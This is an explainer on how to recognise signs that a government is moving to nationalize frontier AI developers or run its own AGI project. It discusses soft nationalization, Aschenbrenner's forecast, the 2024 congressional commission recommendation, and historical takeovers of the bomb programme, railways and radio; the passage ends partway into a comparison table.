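# Signs that a government is moving to nationalize AI developers or run its own AGI project

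## What would count as nationalization or a government-run AGI project?

Nationalization is the transfer of a private company or its assets to state ownership. Governments have nationalized railways, banks, coal mines and oil fields, sometimes to fight a war and sometimes to rescue a failing firm. In the 2020s, politicians and researchers began to ask whether a government might do the same to the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. These systems already outperform people at some cybersecurity tasks, and the American military and intelligence agencies use them. A government that came to see the technology as decisive for its security could buy or seize the companies, leave them in private hands but direct them through law and contract, or build its own system.

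*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a study of global AI governance published in October, finds that private firms still make many of the most important decisions, including what to build, how fast to build it, which safeguards to add, and when to release it. A government could take over some of these decisions without buying shares in the companies.

A *frontier developer* is a company or laboratory that trains the most capable AI models of its time. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all qualify. A firm can lose this status if it stops improving its models while others advance. Chip makers and companies that rent out computing power are not frontier developers unless they train such models themselves, though a government can influence a developer through them.

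*AGI*, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work. Definitions differ, and some writers focus on more capable systems. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) worry mostly about systems that go well beyond human experts in every field. A good chatbot that a government built for its civil servants would not meet either standard.

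### Five things a state can control

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) says that frontier AI has no single centre of control. Developers, investors and the hospitals or banks that deploy the systems each have powers the others lack. Government power over AI also takes several separate forms. The Cairo Review's mid-2026 essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats formal seizure of a company as the far end of a continuum and focuses instead on who has custody of a model, who may release it, who gets access and who has the final say. Interpreting signs of a takeover requires distinguishing government control over five things: who uses a model and for what, when it is released, who gets chips and electricity, what research the developer does, and who owns the company.

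Rules about how AI is used are the most familiar form of state oversight. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites the European Union's AI Act, which bans certain applications, such as the active manipulation of users, as an early example. The EU owns no frontier developer and does not set any developer's research agenda. In early 2026 the US Department of War clashed with Anthropic over the use of Claude, the company's family of models. Anthropic was already supplying Claude for classified work but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the department reportedly objected. The Cairo Review describes the dispute as being over who draws the line between lawful, safe use and strategically necessary use. Anthropic would have continued to own and develop Claude whichever side won.

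In June 2026 the US government briefly took control of the release of AI models without owning the developer. Its intervention made two of the most capable American models unavailable worldwide for 18 days (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). The best-known case was Anthropic's Fable 5. Officials believed they had learned of a way around its safeguards, while Anthropic said the problem was limited. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* (2026) argues that American developers can lose a flagship product with little warning until Congress acts.

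State control over chips and power is easiest to see in China. The agency that supervises the central government's state-owned companies has pressed them to invest more in computing. The state can also build large computing platforms and steer purchases while private laboratories remain formally autonomous, hiring their own staff and answering to their own investors. But a laboratory that depends on state computing has a reason to keep officials content.

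For research, the example from outside the AI industry is Sandia National Laboratories, which works for the US Department of Energy's National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for nuclear weapons. According to the acknowledgements of *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a wholly owned subsidiary of the industrial group Honeywell runs the laboratory under a government contract. The government sets the laboratory's missions, but the researchers are employed by the subsidiary, and Honeywell remains in private hands.

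Government ownership of an AI company does not always include control. Two American plans for public shareholding were circulating in June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been discussing a plan with the Trump administration in which companies would hand over shares voluntarily and the returns would go to public purposes such as dividends for households. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would take half the stock of the largest AI firms through a one-time tax payable in shares, with voting rights and board seats, according to a separate article in Fortune (2026). Both plans would make the public an owner, but only Sanders's is designed to let the government block a company's decisions. In *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, Wu (2026) uses this distinction to compare which forms of ownership redistribute AI's gains and which strengthen public oversight.

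### Soft nationalization

*Soft nationalization* is growing state control over private developers through law, contracts and pressure, without a transfer of ownership. The term also implies a forecast that control in the United States will build up through many separate policies rather than through a single government project that absorbs the industry.

The argument is that Washington wants military and technological superiority, above all over China, and some assurance that its enemies won't get dangerous capabilities. It can pursue both without owning an AI developer, through measures that each cost far less than buying one. Officials who worry about theft can demand security clearances and audits. If they fear a particular training run, they can require a licence for it, and if they fear surprises, they can station an inspector inside the laboratory, as the US nuclear regulator does at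 power plants. They can also restrict who buys access to a model, or reserve computing for defence work.

Buying a frontier developer would be very hard. Some have parent companies worth more than a trillion dollars each, with AI laboratories too entangled in the rest of the business to separate cleanly. The Cairo Review also lists legal questions that would take a long time to settle, including compensation, liability, antitrust and the constitution. A takeover might also destroy the competition and financial rewards that helped put American companies ahead. The government would therefore use one policy tool after another as events alarmed it, and turn to ownership last.

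An essay in the Cairo Review makes much the same forecast, with government control growing in stages. First, the government learns what developers are doing through reports, model tests and disclosure of large computing clusters. A 2023 executive order began this by using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on production for national defense, to make developers share safety-test results. Next, permission becomes conditional, and the government takes part in decisions about risky deployments and who may have a model. The developer's work and the state's then begin to merge, through classified development and government priority on chips and power. Outright nationalization becomes a serious option only if all this fails, or in a crisis. According to the essay, soft nationalization is already under way in the United States.

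Whether that is right depends on how much state involvement the term requires. If an ordinary contract or a voluntary safety test is enough, it covers nearly everything. Governments inspect and license most large industries, but few people would say that the United States has soft-nationalized aviation. Opponents of state involvement can blur the distinction too. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Adam Thierer treats calls for central management of a technology and calls for government ownership of it as versions of one recurring demand. A more useful test is whether the state can tell a developer what to do, as well as what not to do. Aviation regulators ground aircraft, but they do not choose which aircraft Boeing designs. The June 2026 shutdown, though drastic, was a prohibition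 and so does not meet that test.

A more serious objection is that high prices and legal trouble, which would restrain a government that regarded AI as an important industry, would restrain it much less if it believed a private company was about to build something that could overturn the balance of power. It would then probably find the money and legal arguments it needed. Defenders of the soft forecast can answer that politicians take years to become so alarmed and will try less drastic measures along the way, so that by then ownership would add little to the control they already had. This seems right about the sequence of events, but a long enough series of government orders could still leave a company private in name only.

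*What AI nationalization could really look like*, Ufberg's June 2026 article in Fast Company, reports three degrees of nationalization described by Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank. The bluntest is for the government to buy the company outright. Hammond finds this implausible because the leading firms are so expensive and because the government would probably damage what it was trying to control. The second is to nationalize part of the upside, for instance through a sovereign wealth fund that holds shares for the public. Hammond sees a plausible case for this, but does not endorse Sanders's 50 percent tax or the votes and board seats that go with it. The third is to steer companies through procurement rules, military contracts, export controls, security designations and pressure from the White House. Hammond calls this "the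 much more likely pathway".

These arrangements do not quite form a single scale, because ownership and control can vary separately. A public fund could collect large dividends and have no more say over research than any other small investor. A government could also exert strong influence through contracts and export controls without owning any shares. Moving towards a wealth fund is therefore a step towards controlling the laboratories only if the shares come with votes or vetoes.

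History gives some support to the steering forecast. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that governments have eventually gained authority over every dual-use technology (one with both civilian and military uses) that changed the balance of state power, whether it began in a government programme, as the atomic bomb did, or in a private firm. They took control of strategic applications without needing to own the underlying science. The claim is sweeping, and it is true partly by construction, because the paper limits it to national security applications, where the government is usually the customer.

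### A project run by the state

The fullest alternative to this is a centralised project, in which the US government brings AGI development under its direct control. More generally, a *government-run AGI project* is a programme to build AGI in which the state directs the goals, budget, staff and computing. A centralised project has a single chain of command, and the person at the top can decide what to train next, whereas in the soft forecast many agencies each have some influence over several competing companies.

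Barnett and Scher call the American version a US National Project. In their scenario, the government takes increasingly direct control of domestic AI development and tries to hold other countries back. It might centralise all the leading developers or champion one of them. The project could begin by nationalizing existing companies, as a new and independent government effort, or as a public-private partnership that might later be fully nationalized. They expect some such attempt but oppose it because they think a race to build these systems would leave too little time for caution.

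Nationalization and a government-run project can each happen without the other. A government could buy a developer but keep its managers and leave its research unchanged. It could also build its own laboratory without taking a stake in any company, although it would then compete with companies for the same chips and the same few thousand specialists, and might be tempted to requisition both.

Some proposals are borderline cases. *Bernie Sanders' AI sovereign wealth fund plan is good* (2026), a notice from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, describes a counter-proposal by two of the center's affiliates, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier. They want an "AI Public Option", in which public institutions develop and operate models under democratic control, at federal or state level. This would be government-run, but it would be an AGI project only if its builders aimed to develop AGI and received enough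 training compute (the total number of calculations used to train a model) for that goal, so a modest public model for schools and benefit offices would not count.

An alliance of states and companies is harder to classify. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers three possible builders of advanced AI, up to and including AGI: the big technology companies, national governments, and a US-led partnership between allied states and private firms. It objects to a national project because concentrating so much power could undermine democracy at home and frighten other states. The partnership it prefers would still put the largest training runs in one computing cluster, but with several decision-makers instead of one. Such a project would be about as centralised as a national one, and it would be government-run to the extent that the member states, rather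 than the companies, set its goals.

### What makes a sign informative

Here, a *sign* is a publicly observable event that may come before state control. It is informative only if it is more likely to happen when state control is coming than when it is not. Its *diagnostic value* is how much more likely it is in the first case.

Military contracts are a weak sign by this measure, because a defence ministry would buy models from private companies whether or not it planned to take over AI development later. Review of models before release is also compatible with a lasting private industry. Charles Jennings, an AI strategist whom Ufberg interviewed, wants experts to examine the most powerful models before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. Companies would still build, own and sell the models, and a country could keep that system for decades.

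Other events would be much harder to explain as regulation, such as an order that moved a developer's researchers to a secure government site or a rule that let officials choose its next training run. A government would need something like these measures to direct the work, but would have little use for them if it only wanted to regulate it.

The value of a sign also depends on the outcome in question. A law that gave the Treasury half the voting shares in OpenAI would be nationalization, or close to it, but the Treasury might want only the dividends and not a role in running an AGI project. A large appropriation for a government training cluster would be good evidence of whether the state meant to build a rival to OpenAI, but little evidence of who would own OpenAI itself.

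A government stake in an AI developer can be a misleading sign of nationalization. In July 2026, Tech Policy Press suggested that giving the state 1, 2 or 5 percent of their shares could serve companies as political insurance, because they could then tell citizens that the profits of AI were not reserved for founders and investors. If so, a developer that gives 2 percent to a public fund makes its own nationalization less likely.

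## Who has called for a government-run AGI project, and do such calls predict one?

People who want a state AGI project usually say so in public, so their calls are the easiest sign to observe. Most of these calls invoke the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) finds comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons throughout government rhetoric, policy debate and news coverage. But people use the phrase for different purposes. *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* (Scott, 2026) calls for an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project to deal with the dangers of AI, which is nearly the opposite of racing to build it.

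### Aschenbrenner's argument

The best-known argument for a state project is *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He presents it more as a forecast than a wish, predicting that the US government will end up in charge whether or not anyone likes the idea.

Aschenbrenner bases his forecast on military power. He argues that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, would produce new weapons and speed up economic growth, and that a lead of a few months might decide a war. He thinks the entire American arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. In his view, a government that believed this would not leave the development of superintelligence to a San Francisco startup, just as it would not have left the atomic bomb to a private company.

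Aschenbrenner also thinks a private company could not do some jobs by itself, the first of which is preventing theft. Chinese spies would try to steal a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with a copy has the model. Stopping them would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring of staff, offices built for classified work, and physical protection for the data centres. He suggests that security alone is, in a sense, reason enough for a government project.

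He also worries that the head of a company with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. Courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the armed forces, whereas the special governance structures of AI laboratories "collapsed the first time they were tested". He doubts that competing companies would slow down when a model looked unsafe. A single project with a comfortable lead could delay a training run by three months, but a company with a rival close behind might not dare to. He thinks regulation works too slowly for a year in which the situation changes every week. He also argues that only a government could assemble an alliance of democracies and offer other countries a share of the benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects.

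Aschenbrenner expects officials to act late and suddenly, as they did over Covid-19. In late February 2020 most of them were still playing down the pandemic, and within weeks Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. He expects them to act on AI once leading scientists, executives and officials agree that AGI is close and a frightening demonstration supports that view, such as a model hacking critical systems on its own or helping a novice make a biological weapon. The discovery of Chinese spies inside an American AI lab might also prompt them to act.

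The AGI project Aschenbrenner describes would not require the government to formally seize the laboratories. He says the relationship might resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture of the government, the cloud companies and the laboratories. The laboratories would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). He wants the Senate to confirm the key officials, and he expects private firms to take up civilian applications once the dangerous period is over, much as Boeing went from building bombers to building the 707 airliner. His proposal would be soft nationalization until the merger and a government-run AGI project afterward.

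### The forecast against events

Aschenbrenner predicted that the mood in Washington would turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, and that officials would ask whether the country needed an AGI Manhattan Project. He expected the project to begin between late 2026 and 2028, with a few hundred core researchers moving to a secure site and the government and its partners building a trillion-dollar computing cluster at record speed. He expected superintelligence to follow by 2030.

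According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of the essay's forecasts, most of those about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course by May 21, 2026, but the political ones had done much worse. The laboratories had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars, and the democracies had not formed a coordinated coalition. The government had not invoked the Defense Production Act for any such project, and it had loosened export controls, although Aschenbrenner wanted the technology locked down.

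Washington became more alarmed after that. The June shutdown of Fable 5 followed within weeks, and in October President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI. The mood therefore turned sombre roughly when Aschenbrenner predicted. But the shutdown fits his forecast less well, because it left the developer in charge of its own research.

It is too early to call the forecast wrong, since its window runs until the end of 2028. But the gap between the technical and political records does count against its proposed mechanism, in which AI capabilities alarm officials, who then build a project. Aschenbrenner could fairly answer that he predicted a sudden turn, so a quiet 2026 is consistent with his forecast. However, this means that hardly anything before 2028 could prove him wrong, so the forecast is little help to someone watching for signs in the meantime.

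### Replies to the case for one project

In *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, Tabarrok (2024) grants Aschenbrenner's main premises that investment will grow enormously, that it will be enough to reach AGI, and that AGI will be essential to military competition. Tabarrok argues that a state takeover still doesn't follow, because states buy many technologies they could not fight without. American forces depend on fuel and semiconductors from private firms, yet nobody expects the Pentagon to take over the chip industry because of this.

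Aschenbrenner's comparison with Boeing seems to concede much of this, so the remaining disagreement is about how much control a customer gets. The Pentagon can tell a bomber factory what to build because nobody else buys bombers, but AI developers have other customers. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue was approaching $47 billion in May 2026. A defence contract of ordinary size gives the government little control over a firm that large. Tabarrok's point is a strong objection to the claim that the government must own the laboratories, but a weaker one to the claim that it will want to direct them, since being a customer might not be enough to achieve that.

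Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang raised a different problem in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the risk of sabotage by rival states. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that a state which saw a rival close to superintelligence would fear for its survival and try to sabotage the work, first by hacking the training runs and, if that failed, perhaps by attacking the data centres. In their view, a Manhattan Project for AI would be hard to hide and its purpose would be obvious, so rivals would act against it, as The Digital Speaker's *AI's Manhattan Project?* summarises the warning.

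Aschenbrenner had already anticipated sabotage, and treats it as another reason to put the military and intelligence agencies in charge of protection. Both sides therefore agree that data centres would become targets, but they disagree over whether government involvement does more to protect them or to provoke an attack. Large private clusters are also visible from space, and China would have reason to fear a superintelligence in OpenAI's hands too. A state project would add a declared national aim, so China could no longer believe that the Americans were only building products. The argument that government involvement provokes attacks therefore applies most to an announced crash programme, and much less to the gradual merger that Aschenbrenner thinks likely.

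Gibbons points out that under the nuclear model, the US president alone can order a launch, and that polls find most Americans uneasy about this. Gibbons sees the same danger in AI company heads deciding by themselves to release models that might eventually harm millions of people. Moving that decision to a president would subject it to elections and courts but still leave one person with a great deal of power over a technology that has far more uses than a bomb.

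In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, the research group Forethought says it is very unclear whether centralising Western development would be good or bad overall, but tentatively guesses that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. If several projects exist, each can expose or outbid the others, and a president who wanted to misuse the technology would need the cooperation of more than one. However, each project must also watch its competitors, which is Aschenbrenner's worry about safety. Forethought advises working to make either arrangement better and spending less effort on making a single project more likely. Aschenbrenner agrees with the first part of this advice. He calls the project inevitable and says the main open question is whether it will be competent.

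In 2025, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed an "open global investment" model as an alternative to control of AGI by a few founders or by a state. Companies would develop AGI under rules set by a government, and people and institutions worldwide could buy shares. Foreigners with a stake in success would have less reason to fear or sabotage the work. The model's weakness is that the host government would still control the courts and the territory, so foreign shareholders would keep their stake only as long as that government honoured their claim. It would be most tempted to stop doing so in the sort of crisis that Aschenbrenner describes.

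### The 2024 recommendation to Congress

On November 19, 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" that would be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". This was the first of the report's 32 recommendations. Congress created the Commission in 2000 to study relations with China and advise lawmakers.

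The Commission described AGI as systems that would match or beat people in every cognitive domain and "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which many writers would call superintelligence. (Early quotations in MeriTalk and the newsletter Hyperdimensional have "usurp" instead of "surpass", so the Commission probably corrected the text later.) It asked Congress to authorize and fund broad, multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also asked the secretary of defense to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority for military orders, so that suppliers would have to fill those orders before any others.

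The recommendation reads more like a procurement plan than its title suggests. Tong noted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the Commission stressed public-private partnerships but gave no specific investment strategy. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea to the others, told Axios (2025) that the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies and that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. He described both the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme as contracts with industry. Kuiken acknowledged the risk that humans might lose control of AGI but said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese.

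That answer conflicts with part of Aschenbrenner's case. He favors a single project partly because it would be able to slow down. The Commission wrote "racing" into the programme's purpose, and a three-month delay would be hard to justify under that mandate.

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) agree that American leadership in AGI is vital, but they call the Manhattan Project too narrow a model and prefer Apollo, which they describe as a whole-of-society effort. The signs to look for would differ, because a project modeled on the Manhattan Project would draw people and money into a closed military effort, while one modeled on Apollo would spread contracts widely and publicly.

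*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a later staff paper for the Commission's research working group, finds that China is relying on cheap, openly available models and their wide adoption in factories and services, and less on a single breakthrough. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that four American companies made at least $350 billion of AI-related capital investment in 2025, against less than $40 billion for China's main cloud providers. The largest American model of that year in Luong's comparison used about 33 times the training compute of the largest Chinese one. Luong leaves open whether China prefers this strategy or adopted it because chips are scarce. If scarcity is the reason, China could still start a crash programme once it has enough chips. Advocates of an American project base their case on a Chinese sprint to AGI, but in early 2026 the evidence for one was thin. Their model, the Manhattan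 Project, shows that a country can be wrong about a rival's efforts, because Germany had given up on a full-scale bomb programme in 1942 while the Americans still believed they were racing it.

In February 2025, Congress was busy with a budget bill, and the commissioners were still circulating the report containing the recommendation among lawmakers and officials. None of the six public hearings behind the Commission's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) had AI in its title. Eighteen months after the recommendation, there was still no crash programme of the kind it or Aschenbrenner had described.

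### Karp, Altman and Ackerman

By 2026 some people who stood to lose from nationalization were talking about it. Alex Karp runs Palantir, which sells data and AI software to armies and governments. In March, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, Karp said that an industry that threatened everyone's white-collar job and let down the military would bring nationalization on itself. In June he told the business show TBPN that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize". Karp had been warning other executives for six months. In his mocking account, transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Alexander Karp on AI regulation*, they replied that nobody would nationalize companies so likable and valuable.

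Karp's reasons are about public anger. Lichtenberg reports that companies had announced more than 142,000 technology layoffs in 2026 by early June, and that several of them cited investment in AI. Karp suspects that some used AI as an excuse for business trouble. He told executives to be more disciplined, arguing that every such boast about AI wins voters for Senator Bernie Sanders. A few days later he told CNBC that in two years people would wonder why Sanders had asked for only half of the companies' stock. The Next Web's *Palantir's Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50%* (2026) reported this as a forecast of full nationalization within two years, which goes further than the words it quotes. It also notes that Karp did not say what nationalization would do to Palantir.

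If executives act on Karp's warning, as he hopes, nationalization becomes less likely. OpenAI's Sam Altman has gone further and mused that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he admitted that he did not know what would happen. His remark is somewhat relevant because Aschenbrenner's merger needs willing companies. Altman also has a business reason to want the state as a partner, since OpenAI's internal documents, according to Lichtenberg, project a loss of $14 billion for 2026.

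On the left, the journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to take the AI companies without paying their owners. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, published on November 2, Ackerman (2026) responds to readers who had read an earlier column as a bailout plan. One of them had mentioned the huge sums France paid to industry when it nationalized companies in the 1980s. Ackerman rules out any such payments. He sees the issue as one of sovereignty and argues that the public should take what he calls a weapon of mass destruction from the few unaccountable people who control it.

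Much of Ackerman's evidence comes from the industry. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Anthropic has also promoted a draft bill under which regulators would block a model that risked more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Ackerman reads these thresholds as permission to cause any smaller harm. That's uncharitable, because the thresholds only determine when a model is blocked, and other laws still cover lesser harms. His broader complaint is harder to answer. Outsiders can't see inside the laboratories, so they can't tell whether such forecasts are sincere or a way to impress investors, and he thinks either would disqualify the present owners.

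Ackerman names the Defense Production Act as the legal means for a takeover, but confiscation without payment would immediately conflict with the constitutional requirement to compensate owners when the government takes private property. His stated aim is more modest. He wants the American left to grow comfortable with talk of taking industries from their owners. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders would have the state take over OpenAI and Anthropic if investors abandon them (*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, 2026).

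Free-market critics reply that state ownership would worsen the problem its supporters fear. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on June 5 that nationalization would speed up the fusion of companies and government, and could leave America with social controls like China's even if it won the AI race. He also reminded conservatives that the next Democratic administration would inherit any powers they created. Adam Thierer goes further, objecting to central management as well as state ownership.

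These objections are strong against Ackerman's plan, which would give whoever won the next election what he himself calls a weapon of mass destruction. They are weaker against Aschenbrenner. He agrees that governments are often incompetent, and he would almost never favour heavy state involvement in an industry. He makes an exception for superintelligence because he thinks it is a weapon, and free-market thinkers have generally accepted that governments should control the most destructive weapons. The main disagreement is whether AI is more like the nuclear bomb or the computer.

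### What has followed the calls

Commentators would talk about nationalization whether or not a takeover was coming, because the companies are rich, people fear for their jobs, and comparisons to the Manhattan Project attract readers. Suppose, for illustration, that such talk would appear in 95 percent of the futures that lead to a takeover and in 90 percent of those that don't. Hearing it should then raise someone's estimate of the chance of a takeover from 10 percent to about 10.5 percent. No money or law has followed directly from Aschenbrenner's essay, Karp's interviews or Ackerman's column. They may still matter indirectly, since the Commission made its recommendation five months after the essay appeared.

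An advisory body's recommendation is somewhat better evidence. Commissioners have to agree on a text, they have access to classified briefings, and their report goes to legislators. But the Commission makes dozens of recommendations a year and faces no penalty when Congress ignores one. The most prominent American proposal for an AGI project came from such a body. It drew a burst of attention but has not led to a programme so far.

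Officials who control budgets have done more. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" on a visit to Oak Ridge National Laboratory. That November the government began the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme that joins national-laboratory computing, data and AI for science. The order that set it up also compares it to the Manhattan Project. On June 5, 2026, hours after Sacks had argued against nationalization, President Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. His administration already held stakes in roughly 20 companies, according to a Cato Institute estimate that Lichtenberg cites, so his remark deserved more attention than the same words from a columnist.

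Yet officials' words are a poor guide to the form state action will take. Wright's phrase suggests a race to a decisive weapon, but the programme that followed is for science. Officials also contradict one another. Stan (2026), in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, reports that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in October 2026 that AI laboratories must own their risks. That position leaves responsibility with the companies. Two or three cases are also too few to establish a rule, and some speeches probably come after the decision they seem to predict.

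The details of a proposal are better evidence of a government's plans than the metaphor used to describe it. An official can say "Manhattan Project" without committing the government to anything, but one who asks Congress for several years of contracting authority, with a stated sum and a named agency in charge, has to defend the request and give up something else to fund it. The Commission's two specific measures would be stronger signs than its "Manhattan Project" phrase if Congress or the Pentagon adopted them, but they would show only that the government wanted AGI quickly and would pay for it. An observer would have to read the contracts to learn whether officials or the companies would decide what to train.

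## What came before earlier state takeovers of industry and research?

The original Manhattan Project began as a small research effort that civilians ran for almost three years before the Army took charge. The US government also took control of the railways and radio during the First World War, in both cases after publicly visible steps. These cases help us judge which public moves matter now, but only if we compare them with technologies that the military funded heavily and never took over.

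### The atomic bomb

After German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, physicists in America asked the Army and Navy for research money and got none. On August 2, 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter by the physicist Leo Szilard that warned President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Roosevelt set up an advisory committee in October. The Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium* describes this as the federal government's first administrative step towards the bomb. In February 1940 the committee's chairman allocated the first funding, $6,000, to Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia University. Fermi had seen "little likelihood of an atomic bomb" the year before, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme.

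In June 1940 Roosevelt moved the uranium committee into a new National Defense Research Committee, led by the engineer Vannevar Bush. It had its own money, so uranium research no longer depended on the Army and Navy for funding. A year later Bush obtained a stronger agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, because the first could fund research but lacked the authority to develop and procure the results. University laboratories still did the work under contract.

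The Army joined the programme when the scientists needed factories. In June 1942 Bush and the Army agreed to split the work, and the Corps of Engineers took over engineering, materials and site selection. *The Manhattan Project* puts the Corps's share at $54 million, about 60 percent of the proposed 1943 budget and 9,000 times the first grant. The scientists kept about $30 million for university research and pilot plants. The Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District in August and put Leslie Groves in charge in September. By December the Army was responsible for the whole programme, and it replaced the research office's remaining contracts with its own. The project eventually cost nearly $2 billion, more than nine-tenths of it for factories and the production of fissionable material.

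An attentive outsider in 1940 could have known that fission was possible and that the president had created an agency for military research. Wartime secrecy hid most of what came next, including the programme's transfer to the Army, but the debate about keeping government control was public. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the programme from the Army to a civilian commission and made the government the owner of the country's fissionable material. Congress let companies own reactors in 1954, but the state kept the weapons. The Manhattan Project was a government-run project rather than a nationalization, because the government had built the industry itself, with firms such as DuPont as contractors, and no private owner had a claim to get it back.

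### The railways

American railways were already heavily regulated private businesses when the First World War began. The Hepburn Act of 1906 had given the federal Interstate Commerce Commission power over their rates, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, Woodrow Wilson seizes the nation's railroads* (2021). Many lines were in receivership by late 1915, according to History.com's *U.S. government takes over control of nation's railroads* (2009). On August 29, 1916, Congress passed an Army spending act with a clause that let the president take possession of any transport system in wartime. President Woodrow Wilson raised the subject again in his annual address that December and asked for authority to draft train crews into military service.

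When the United States entered the war in April 1917, railway executives formed a board of five to run the competing lines as one system, though it had no legal power to do so. The best route for a war shipment might take freight from one company and give it to a rival, and the board could not rearrange charges or compensate the losers (Wilson, 1917, *Government Assumption of Control of Transportation Systems*). Some companies followed its requests anyway and lost money. Meanwhile, loaded cars jammed the approaches to the Atlantic ports. In early December, the Interstate Commerce Commission told Congress it could either suspend most antitrust law so that the railways could combine, or take them over (*Financial History*, 2024).

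Wilson decided on the takeover on December 26, and it took effect two days later. He pointed out that every other great power in the war had already done the same, so Americans could also have taken those foreign takeovers as a sign.

The government took possession of the railways but did not buy them. Directors kept running their companies as usual unless the treasury secretary, William McAdoo, ordered otherwise. Owners received a guaranteed annual payment equal to their average net operating income over the three years to June 1917, and Financial History puts the eventual total at just over $1 billion. The railways returned to private hands on March 1, 1920, after 26 months of government control. One critic had predicted that they never would when the administration's bill reached Congress in January 1918 without a firm end date.

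### Radio and the creation of RCA

Signs that the US government might take over radio were public for years. A 1912 law let the president close private stations or use them in wartime. After war broke out in Europe in August 1914, Wilson barred American stations from sending unneutral messages, and the Navy placed censors in several of them. American Marconi, a British-controlled company that dominated the business, disputed the Navy's authority. According to Howeth's *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (1963), the company's station at Siasconset, Massachusetts, accepted a British cruiser's request for supplies without consulting the censor, and the Navy closed the station for almost four months. By July 1915 the Navy was also running two private stations that exchanged messages with Germany.

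In late 1916 the navy secretary, Josephus Daniels, urged Congress to buy every commercial radio station within two years and to license no more. He wanted this partly because transmissions spread in all directions and drowned one another out. For the same reason, Daniels (1917) called radio "a natural Government monopoly" in *Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels to President Woodrow Wilson*, a letter he drafted in March and did not send. Congress was still considering the bill when the United States entered World War I. Under an executive order of April 6, 1917, the Navy took over 59 commercial stations.

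It then bought many of them, which the government never did with the railways. By December 1918 it owned all but sixteen of the country's commercial shore stations, according to the New York Herald's *Navy's Control of Radio a Big Factor in War* (1918). A congressman told Daniels that he had done this "without the consent of Congress". Republicans, who favoured private industry, had just won both chambers, and on January 16, 1919, the House committee unanimously shelved Daniels's bill. On March 1, 1920, the government returned the stations it had borrowed but not bought, along with the railways. The Navy still owned most of the coastal stations, and Congress let it carry commercial messages wherever private service was inadequate, at first for two years and from 1927 permanently.

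Naval officers failed to get a state monopoly on radio, so they helped create a private one. General Electric was negotiating to sell the Marconi companies 24 of its powerful new transmitters for about $3 million, plus royalties or development costs. The officers feared the sale would give Britain control of long-distance radio. In April 1919 they appealed to the patriotism of the company's directors and mentioned the president's interest. General Electric broke off the talks, bought out the British shareholders of American Marconi and used the business to found the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) that October. Radio Broadcast, a 1920s magazine, called it obviously impracticable for the government to run international stations as a business.

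RCA's charter required directors to be American citizens and capped foreigners' votes at 20 percent of the stock. The company also invited a naval officer to its board meetings. These arrangements gave the Navy little lasting power, although they resemble soft nationalization. Daniels refused to endorse the deal his officers had negotiated, and Howeth dates the decline of the Navy's control over radio policy from that refusal. Within 30 months, RCA's chairman said he knew of no department that could speak with authority on radio.

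### How much warning there was

| Takeover | Early step | Last public warning | State control | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
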